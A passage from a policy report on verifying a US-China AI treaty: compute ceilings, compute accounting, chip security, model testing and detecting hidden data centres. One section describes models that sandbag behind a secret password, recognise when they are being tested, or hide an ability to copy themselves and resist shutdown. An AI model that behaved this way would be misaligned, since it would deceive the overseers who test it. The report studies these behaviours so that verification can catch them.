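Liu Chong directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. He argues that AI is changing too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous development. He proposes a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes, according to 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean account of a South China Morning Post report from September 2026.

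Liu wants the two countries to start by agreeing on how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which kinds of behaviour count as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. They would not have to share model parameters or adopt the same industrial policy, and this minimum cooperation would continue even if their rivalry worsened.

He leaves the levels to be negotiated. For a single danger, an AI system that copies itself and resists shutdown, they might look like this invented example:

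| Level | Evidence | What both states do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No system can do it in tests | Exchange test results twice a year |
| 2 | A system does it in a controlled test | Give notice of large training runs |
| 3 | A system does it outside a test | Stop training larger systems |
| 4 | Operators can't shut it down within a day | Stop all frontier training and restrict use |

With graded levels, each step is small, so a state that loses an argument about the evidence loses less than it would under a complete ban. That should make the early levels easier to accept. But states would have three boundaries to argue over instead of one, and AI could pass two of them while states were still discussing the first. Graded levels would work much better if the response began automatically and states argued afterwards.

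A fixed ceiling would bind both states before anything went wrong. Response levels would let both continue until there was evidence of danger, which suits a follower that still hopes to catch up and a leader that doubts the danger. Liu wants American companies to go first in disclosing risks because many of their best models are closed to outsiders, so his plan would burden the leader first. The leader would lose more in the end under the MIRI draft, since Scher and colleagues accept that it gives up America's technological lead.

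Governments could also combine the two approaches. The draft already has different rules for small, medium and large training runs, and Liu's agreed point for stopping training would become a red line once the governments wrote it down. They could discuss a red line in the new US-China dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its future talks could cover protocols for responding to uncontrollable AI agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

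### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

A treaty can begin with modest limits and tighten them as the evidence improves. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did this for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It first required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by about the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

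The parties review the limits using regular reports from expert panels, which can't change the limits themselves. Separate panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. The last panel is especially useful to negotiators because it tells them how soon each industry could stop using a substance.

To tighten the schedule for a chemical that the treaty already covers, the parties first seek consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries voting. The change normally takes effect six months after official notice and binds every party without new ratification, including those that voted against it. In practice the parties have adopted these adjustments by consensus, but a state that holds out knows that the others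 could outvote it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

An AI treaty could use the same division. Parties might lower the compute ceiling by vote but need an amendment to regulate something new, such as how people use finished models.

Trade rules gave outsiders a reason to join. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties and later stop exporting to them, although non-parties that met the limits could be exempted. Developing countries also got a ten-year delay and a fund to help pay for the change. Every member of the UN eventually joined. The MIRI draft would apply similar pressure through chip sales, which it would presume acceptable between members and forbidden to outsiders. That pressure could be strong because few companies make advanced AI chips.

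The comparison is weaker for the two states that matter most, the leader and the follower. Trade rules can draw third countries into an agreement, but these two have to agree first. Voting doesn't help either, because a two-thirds majority of two states requires both. A vote could overrule one of them only if other countries had votes too, and neither is likely to let other countries decide the size of its AI programme.

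CFCs also offered no country a path to military dominance, and companies could develop and sell substitutes for them. A government that wants a lead over its rival in AI has no substitute for that lead. The science of ozone loss was also easier to turn into a limit. A tonne of a given CFC does about as much damage whenever it is released, but 10²⁴ FLOP of training produces a more capable model every year. Even the protocol's six-month wait would allow a 1.7-fold gain at the threefold annual rate (own arithmetic). Ozone loss was gradual enough for governments to tighten a weak first agreement several times, whereas a single training run above a badly chosen AI ceiling might do irreversible harm.

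### When the parties cannot agree on the risk

Suppose the compute ceiling comes up for renewal when the leader's experts put the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent and the follower's put it at 20. The leader wants to raise the ceiling and the follower wants to lower it. If neither will compromise, the outcome depends on the default they wrote into the agreement.

| Default | What happens | Whom it favours |
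|---|---|---|
| Limits lapse | Large training runs resume | The state that sees less danger or expects to win a race |
| Limits stay | The ceiling keeps the same number | The state content with the current ceiling and, as methods improve, the state that wants more freedom |
| Limits tighten | The ceiling falls on a set schedule | The state that sees more danger |
| Permission to compute lapses | AI chips stop working | The state that can better do without them or has found a way around the lock |

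An expiry date forces governments to review a rule, but it can also let one of them threaten to let the rule lapse. In Gan's example, a lapse that restarted the race would leave both states worse off, so both would have good reason to renew it. But if the leading state were confident of winning, it could refuse to renew unless the follower made concessions.

If a permission expires rather than a limit, a state that refuses to renew it halts the activity instead of freeing it from restriction. Aarne and Petrie examine rules that AI chips would be built to enforce automatically. Each version of the rules might last three months, and a new version would need a digital signature from every approving state. If one refused, the chips would lock when the current version expired. A state that had secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips could then disable everyone else's by withholding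 its signature.

Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some fraction of the approvers extend the old rules when they can't agree on new ones. With only two approvers, requiring both to sign would preserve the threat. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones, and keep using them on chips it claimed to have lost. Numbering every signature in sequence might prevent this, but the technique needs more research. A fallback that always allowed small computations and most uses other than research would make expiry less damaging, though Aarne and Petrie think it would be very hard to build into early versions.

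Vetoes favour the rules already in force. If every approver must accept a new restriction, the state most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules become. In the example, the leader could block a lower ceiling and the follower could block a higher one, so both states would bargain hard over the opening number.

A supermajority rule could keep one state from vetoing changes, but it would let other countries combine against that state. They might, for example, pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by their rival. Major states would therefore probably demand enough votes to block changes alone. If a change needs seven votes out of ten, that means four votes. (Aarne and Petrie's formula gives three, which looks like a mistake, because the other seven could still pass the change.) If both the leader and the follower had enough votes to block changes, the supermajority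 rule would protect them just as a veto does.

A ratchet allows rules to change in only one direction. Aarne and Petrie consider one that only allows rules to be loosened. After a serious accident, governments might ban nearly all large-scale computing and then permit particular uses as they proved safe. Chip owners would not have to fear new restrictions, but governments could not respond to new dangers or force owners to install a security fix.

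A ratchet in the other direction would lower the compute ceiling every year unless both states agreed to stop. The cautious state would have little reason to compromise, since it could get a lower ceiling by waiting. The other state would foresee this and insist on a higher starting point.

Some tightening is necessary just to keep the danger constant. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the ceiling would have to fall by two-thirds each year to allow only the same capability. It would drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years (own arithmetic), and 16 H100s could then reach it in about a week. After that, inspectors would have to look for much smaller collections of chips. The MIRI draft's research restrictions are meant to prevent such improvements in methods. If they failed, a fixed ceiling would gradually allow more capability.

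The draft's emergency power tightens the rules for only thirty days. That may be long enough to stop a dangerous training run, but a government that disagrees only has to wait. The cautious state would have more protection if the lower ceiling stayed in place until the next joint assessment and rose only if both states consented. The other state would probably accept this only if a specified test result or incident had to occur before the ceiling could be lowered, so that the director-general could not halt its programme on judgement alone.

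## Checking declared computing and test results

A compute ceiling restrains a state only if its rival can check that the declared data centres comply with it. The closest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. A plant's operator gives the agency an itemised list of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the list with their own measurements to check whether any is missing. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the agency's tools. The equivalent of the nuclear list is a confidential inventory of a data centre's chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec thinks such an inventory is unlikely for now because no international body has the power to demand one.

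AI inspectors would also learn less from an inventory than nuclear inspectors do. If all of a plant's plutonium is still there, nobody has put it in a bomb, but someone could have used the chips for a banned training run even if none are missing.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from MIRI, describe a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of the work its chips do, and inspectors confirm that the register is accurate. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. In practice this takes five steps:

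| Step | What it proves | Access it needs | Does it work with existing equipment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | How many of each type a declared site holds | Entry to the building | Yes |
| Seal or watch the site | Chips have stayed in place, or stayed switched off | Cameras, seals and repeat visits | Yes |
| Log the activity | What the operator claims to have run, in a form it can't change later | Devices on the network cables, or security features in the chips | Partly |
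| Rerun a sample | The logged jobs really produced the logged results | Code, data and a data centre that both sides trust | No, because nobody has built such a data centre |
| Reconcile the totals | The logged work fills nearly all the available time | The log, power readings and a good estimate of efficiency | Partly |

The first two steps need people more than technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

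The last step depends on a formula that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out for cloud companies reporting to American export-control officials:

compute = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

Utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, is the hardest of the four numbers to check. Suppose the leader declares that a site's 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, spent 30 days serving customers at 40 per cent utilisation, a total of about 10²⁵ FLOP. If the chips could really do that work at 44 per cent, they would finish in just over 27 days. The remaining time would be enough for a secret run of about 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred times the size at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval (own arithmetic).

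Inspectors would therefore have to notice an error of four percentage points. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an unsolved research problem how to work out the best achievable utilisation for a given job and set of chips, and how much power it should draw.

Splitting the secret run among ten such sites would shrink the discrepancy at each to less than half a percentage point. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to do something like this, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres and add up the unexplained time across all of them.

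Restricting what the chips can do would make the sums less critical. Scher and Thiergart favour limits on the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but would not have to see any code, and the limits would probably require only minor changes to existing technology.

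### Checking a log without reading it

An operator could pass any check if it could rewrite its log after learning which jobs the inspectors wanted to see. To show that it hasn't, it can give inspectors a hash of each record when the record is made. A hash is a short string calculated from data. It doesn't reveal the data, but it changes if the data changes, so inspectors can detect later edits.

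*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that would hash all the traffic entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later they would choose some at random, and the operator would have to send the original data for those hashes to a secure facility. The facility would check that the data matched the hashes and rerun the work. The inspectors would learn the result of these checks without seeing the data.

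If the operator has misreported one record in 1,000, a random check of 3,200 records has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false one, however much traffic there is. If only one record in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.3 per cent (own arithmetic). The method is therefore much better at detecting a large secret programme than a single hidden message.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. The gateway rewrites unused parts of each data packet and evens out the timing, because an operator could hide messages in either. The two sides jointly generate any random numbers it needs, using a method neither can rig.

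Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway would make it hard to get the results of a secret run out of the building but would not directly stop the run. Physical monitoring would have to rule out any other cable or radio link. Rerunning the work is also difficult, because the same AI computation can give slightly different results each time. A check that allows for those differences could let an operator hide information in them.

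### How soon inspectors could do this

The most detailed estimates of readiness come from the MIRI survey, Baker and colleagues' report and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In that study, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that states will use AI for secret work and that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites.

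| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | Locate the chips, then account for their time | Six largely independent layers of checks | Hashed records from each site, checked in a neutral data centre |
| Ready soonest | Chip counts and cameras, immediately | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work | Devices attached to networks, perhaps within months |
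| Slowest | Most other mechanisms, after years of research | Chip features and attached devices, which states could probably evade until research advances | New chip features, after several years |
| Verdict on data-centre rules | Probably feasible even soon, given enough access and political will | Achievable if researchers solve the listed problems | Not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort |

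The estimates differ less than they seem to. Harack and colleagues' estimate of a few months is optimistic and covers designing, building and installing a device. They acknowledge many open questions about using one at scale. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on security processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. According to all three reports, a full system is likely to require substantial research first. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early agreement because they think inspectors could often make up for missing technology with more access, such as visits to data centres.

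Baker and colleagues' six layers are security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, if complete, is supposed to be enough on its own to verify compliance, so a state would have to defeat all six. Three independent layers that each caught half of all violations would together catch 88 per cent (own arithmetic). But the layers that rely on people may fail together, because a government that can frighten its engineers out of contacting inspectors can probably also coach them for interviews.

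Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement could rest only on testimony from interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart expect both to work well, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. In the first years of an agreement, however, governments may have little besides such testimony to add to chip counts and cameras.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more confident about declared sites, because inspectors can have the chips there switched off if they can't tell what the chips are doing. Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, operators must likewise power down their chips whenever the available checks don't provide enough assurance, and inspectors or approved devices must confirm that the chips stay off.

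That would work technically, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave out the commercial and political consequences. A state whose banks and hospitals depended on a data centre would be very reluctant to close it over an inspector's doubts. Better checks would let more of the legitimate work continue. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors but only three included rerunning declared work. They consider hidden data centres the harder problem.

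### Chips that report or enforce the rules

Some leading AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets a chip process data that its operator can't read and then prove which code it ran. Future chips might also report their location by exchanging signals with servers in known places. A chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than about 300 kilometres away, because the signal can't travel faster than light (own arithmetic). But anyone who extracted the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

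A chip could report a banned training run or enforce the ban by blocking the run. Aarne and Petrie's proposed security processor could do either. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a kill switch to disable the chips.

A state would take a large risk by filling its data centres with chips that a rival had designed to switch off. Even a reporting feature might conceal a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that would let the designer steal models or falsify reports. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

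In a joint design, engineers from both sides would have to justify every choice to one another, which would make it harder to introduce a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie think this would be especially useful for the tamper-proof casing, because physical defences are harder to check mathematically than software.

If the two sides couldn't work together, each could supply its own security processor. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each side could then trust the device without trusting its rival's processor. Both would still need to trust the casing around the processors, which could perhaps be two nested casings, one made by each side. Duplicate parts might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. They would also let either side sabotage the other by making its own processor give a wrong output,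 which would lock the device.

Alternatively, each side could build the casings for the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie don't recommend doing the same with the security processor, because the maker could use a hidden flaw to restrict its rival's computing.

Separate devices attached to the chips or their cables avoid some of these problems. Harack and colleagues point out that such devices usually don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rivals could make them together in older factories or inspect them more easily. States also wouldn't have to wait for a new generation of chips.

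### How many devices to inspect

A trusted design is no protection if someone alters the devices in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors select a random share of the finished devices for exhaustive testing. If *p* is the share they test and *n* is the number of altered devices, each altered device has a chance of 1 − *p* of escaping selection. The chance that all of them escape is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

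detection probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If inspectors test one device in 1,000 and a batch of 1,000 has been altered, the chance that they test none of the altered devices is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. The chance that they catch at least one is therefore 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. (A footnote in Aarne and Petrie's report mistakenly describes this second formula as the probability of selecting none.) To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, inspectors would need to test about three devices in 1,000, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

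| Altered devices | Chance of detection, testing 1 in 1,000 | Chance of detection, testing 3 in 1,000 | Share to test for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 95% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 10% | 26% | 3% |
| 10 | 1% | 3% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 95% |

(All but the first 63 per cent are own arithmetic.)

The right testing rate depends on how many altered devices a cheater needs. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. With 100 chips, it would take nearly ten months, but factory tests would be much less likely to catch the cheater. Testing three in 1,000 from a production run of a million would use up at most 3,000 chips, worth about $94 million at 2025 prices for Nvidia's H100 (own arithmetic). Testing 3 per cent would cost ten times as much.

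The formula also assumes that the tests detect every altered device they examine. If they miss half of them, the 63 per cent falls to 39 per cent (own arithmetic).

Sampling is almost useless against someone who needs to alter only one device, and Aarne and Petrie say one may be enough to steal a powerful model. They propose adding cameras and inspectors in the factory. They would also assign finished devices to customers at random, so a state that had altered a batch could not arrange to buy all of it.

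### Proving that the tested model is the one in use

A state could also cheat on the tests behind a risk estimate by submitting a weak model for testing and using a stronger one. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The testing facility could calculate a hash of the weights, and monitoring equipment in the data centre could do the same for the model in use. If the hashes match, the weights are identical.

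But even a trivial update changes the hash. Rivals would have to agree on which updates required a new test, or developers who improved their models every week would have to wait for an inspection each time. The hash also doesn't cover the software around the model, which can greatly change what the model can do.

During a test, the developer needs to protect the model's weights, and the tester needs to protect the questions. Anyone who steals the weights gets a working copy of the model without paying to train it. If the developer sees the questions in advance, it can train the model to pass. Harack and colleagues propose running the test in a neutral data centre that both governments would help to build, maintain and secure. The weights and questions would enter in encrypted form, and only the results would leave.

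Confidential computing could limit the facility to running code that both sides had approved. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions soon but warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The leader would lose more from a break-in, since its model would be more valuable to steal.

A secret test may also measure something other than what its owner claims. A follower might submit questions designed to extract the leader's training methods, or write a test so strict that every foreign model fails. Harack and colleagues suggest developing tests of the tests, which could show that private code does what its owner says without revealing all of its contents. They don't expect such checks to be perfect.

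### Why the test conditions have to be fixed

On one day in September 2026, OpenAI's leading public model, GPT-6 Astra, scored both 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on the same test, ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a system has to work out the rules and goals itself. It measures general problem-solving, not danger, but a dangerous-capability test could also produce very different scores for the same model.

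The organisers used two harnesses, meaning the software that connects a model to a test. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort:

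| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, but the harness affects them far more. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. The choice of harness would therefore affect whether a model reached a trigger set at 80 per cent, just as METR's treatment of cheating would affect whether it reached one based on time horizons.

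Comparing scores from different test conditions can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The lower score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored at most 62.7 per cent, so the like-for-like gain was about 55 points, not 92. OpenAI had already reported in July that changing two settings tripled its own scores (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

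The standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers, but the higher score is more relevant for judging danger, because a government or criminal would use whatever software worked best. Rivals could agree to run both kinds of test and apply the trigger to the higher result. They would need to limit how much time and money testers could spend improving the software. Otherwise, a state could keep improving it until its rival's model set off the trigger.

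### What joint tests by national institutes found

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had made freely available. *A Pilot Testing Exercise* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) reports that their scores on a set of school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points. The teams compared code and transcripts and found that they had used different length limits and different ways of extracting the model's answers. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

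For a reading test, each institute deliberately wrote its own instructions for the model. The scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, and the American team, which had put more work into its instructions, got the highest score.

A larger exercise the following year involved nine participants, including Britain, Japan and the European Commission. In one part, described by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, testers gave two models hacking puzzles. When the testers made the models' output more random, one model did worse and the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text the models could process produced almost no extra successes.

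Some failures were the testers' fault. The records showed signs of problems in the test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A stronger model might have found a way around such problems, but a treaty inspector could easily have mistaken the resulting failures for a lack of ability.

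The results also varied between attempts with the same set-up. In one set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 39 in some attempts but not others, and the other model did so with 45. By the same sampling formula, a model that succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts has a 90 per cent chance of failing a single test, but a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tests (own arithmetic). For a dangerous ability, one success may matter more than the average, so an agreement would have to specify the number of attempts and what counts as a pass.

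Marking was also inconsistent. In a separate part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information, two AI models judged how safely other models had behaved. They disagreed with human markers 22 and 27 per cent of the time on the tasks in Farsi.

NAAIMES (2026), as the network is now called, has published a best-practice document on how to run, track and debug tests. UK AISI (2026), the British institute, lists ten members, and China is still not among them. These institutes were trying to help one another and could share their code, but in the first exercise they still had to debug the tests together before their scores agreed. Rivals with a treaty obligation at stake would have more reason to defend their own scores. They could leave less to argue about by registering the full test set-up in advance.

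### Models that behave differently under test

A repeatable test can still give the wrong result if the model behaves differently during testing. A state might train its model to fail dangerous tasks unless given a secret password. The model might also recognise that it is being tested, as the UN panel warned. Seah and colleagues found signs of "simulation awareness" in some outputs from the fraud and privacy tests, where the models used simulated tools.

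A poor score is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than a good one, because the model may be hiding what it can do. Suppose assessors believe there is a 20 per cent chance that a model can copy itself and resist shutdown. If a model with that ability would reveal it in 95 per cent of tests, a test that finds nothing lowers the estimate to about 1 per cent. If it would hide the ability in 80 per cent of tests, the same result lowers the estimate only to about 17 per cent (own arithmetic). Repeating the test would help little if the model recognised it every time and hid the ability.

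Inspectors could make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real work. The neutral data centre could use the hashed logs from compute accounting to replay some genuine requests, and mix test questions among them. If a model refused a dangerous request in an obvious test but carried it out among ordinary work, inspectors would know that the obvious test was unreliable. They could also give the model extra training on the task being tested, since a sudden improvement after very little training would suggest that it already had the skill.

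The developer might object that extra training had created a new danger. The two governments would have to agree in advance how much extra training to allow, and if they allowed too little, a well-hidden ability could still go undetected.

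## Finding undeclared programmes

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. In other buildings there, Iraqi scientists were secretly working out how to enrich uranium for a bomb. They used calutrons, machines with huge magnets that separate the form of uranium needed for a bomb from the rest. The United States had built calutrons during the Second World War and later abandoned them as inefficient, so few foreign analysts were looking for them.

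After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to open its weapons programmes to inspectors. An Iraqi defector told American officials about undeclared uranium enrichment work, and satellite images helped inspectors find the equipment. In June 1991 the inspectors photographed trucks carrying parts of enrichment machines (calutrons) away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme in July.

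The IAEA had mostly been checking what states chose to declare. In 1997 it approved a model for new agreements, called Additional Protocols, which each state can choose whether to accept. States that do must declare more of their nuclear work and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. The agreements also cover certain non-nuclear buildings, such as those next to a declared plant (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023).

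A hidden AI programme would need chips, electricity, cooling and staff, and each of these can leave traces:

| Source | What it can show | Size it could find | False alarms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Who bought chips and how many are missing | No fixed minimum | Chips resold or scrapped without a record | Smuggled chips and false records |
| Satellite and heat images | Buildings, cooling equipment and waste heat | About 10,000 H100 chips, if nobody hides them | Factories and ordinary data centres | Small sites and everything indoors |
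| Electricity use | A large load that barely changes at night | About 10,000 H100 chips, but not their purpose | Cryptocurrency mines and smelters | Power from outside the public grid |
| Construction and supply orders | Permits and purchases of specialised equipment | Hard to estimate | Any new data centre | Converted buildings and state-owned suppliers |
| Intelligence | Messages, payments and hiring | Hard to estimate | Innocent purchases and rumours | Small, disciplined groups |
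| Informants | What the work is for and where it happens | Depends on the number of staff | Grudges and planted stories | Projects with few, loyal staff |
| Inspections on request | What is inside a particular building | Any size, given a location | Secret military sites with no banned AI | Sites that nobody suspects |

### Following the chips

New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that if a suspected state has its own chip factories, inspectors could estimate their maximum output from the floor area and the number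 of printing machines.

Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips by collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server manufacturers. They argue that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. But a sales record may identify the owner without showing where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but its catalogue of large data centres gives the location of only 15 per cent of them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

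Smuggling can create such gaps. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s entered China by the end of 2025 in violation of American export rules, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. In the largest known case, American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. Supermicro is one of the companies whose records Scher and colleagues would rely on. In another case, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at the company's sites.

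The reported smuggling cases, mostly allegations that no court has yet tested, involve nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The estimated total depends on what share of smuggling investigators have found. If every allegation is true, the total would be about 375,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 3 million at 10 per cent (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's central estimate of the rate is 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

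A treaty could improve on this record because both governments would have promised to register their chips. China had no such duty under the export rules, and selling the smuggled chips there was legal. But a government with a secret programme would have a strong reason to protect its smugglers.

### What a hidden site looks like from outside

The chance of seeing a data centre from above depends mainly on its cooling equipment, which grows with the number of chips. The training times below assume that each chip runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second (own arithmetic).

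| H100 chips | Power | What is visible | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large halls, substations and rows of generators | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or big chillers beside a fairly small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 790 years |

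Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 chips if nobody has tried to hide them. This conclusion rests on a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state is hiding its sites, nobody can confidently rule out one with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger one would be difficult to hide.

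Satellites are therefore much more useful for enforcing a high ceiling than a low one. Two of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, an amount of computation that would take a site with 10,000 chips eight years. A site with 1,000 chips could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and it would look like any other medium-sized commercial building.

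Satellite images are also better for watching a known site than for finding a new one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images with companies' public claims. The builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, had promised to have it running by September 2025, but workers were still finishing the roof in November. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. The analysts already knew where to look in both cases, and they warn that even very large data centres may look too generic to identify without prior leads.

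The best time to find an undeclared data centre is during construction, because most data centres take 18 to 30 months to plan and build. Images taken before the roof goes on may even show how many rows of equipment will fit inside. When images don't reveal a site, Epoch AI looks for its address in documents such as building permits. Baker and colleagues would also ask suppliers for their records, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. A state could avoid some of this attention by using an existing building.

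Heat is harder to hide than equipment. The satellite company SatVu says it can take thermal images day and night at 3.5-metre resolution, DataCentreNews UK reports. At that resolution, a building of 2,000 square metres, about the size needed for 10,000 chips, would fill roughly 160 pixels (own arithmetic). An image could therefore show that a supposedly empty warehouse was giving off a lot of heat, but many factories would look similar.

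Electricity records have a similar weakness, because other industrial sites can use power in the same way as a data centre. A data centre draws power steadily around the clock, and a load of 10 megawatts is large enough for a utility to notice. But cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts each (calculated for this report from their combined capacity). Scher and colleagues expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. Shared data would help only if the suspected government had not altered it first.

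### Informants and the Soviet biological weapons programme

Images and power readings can't show what a building is for, but someone who works there may know. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty banned such weapons but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation with tens of thousands of employees that officially developed civilian medicines and vaccines.

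In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a treaty violation, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The dispute lasted until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged it in 1992.

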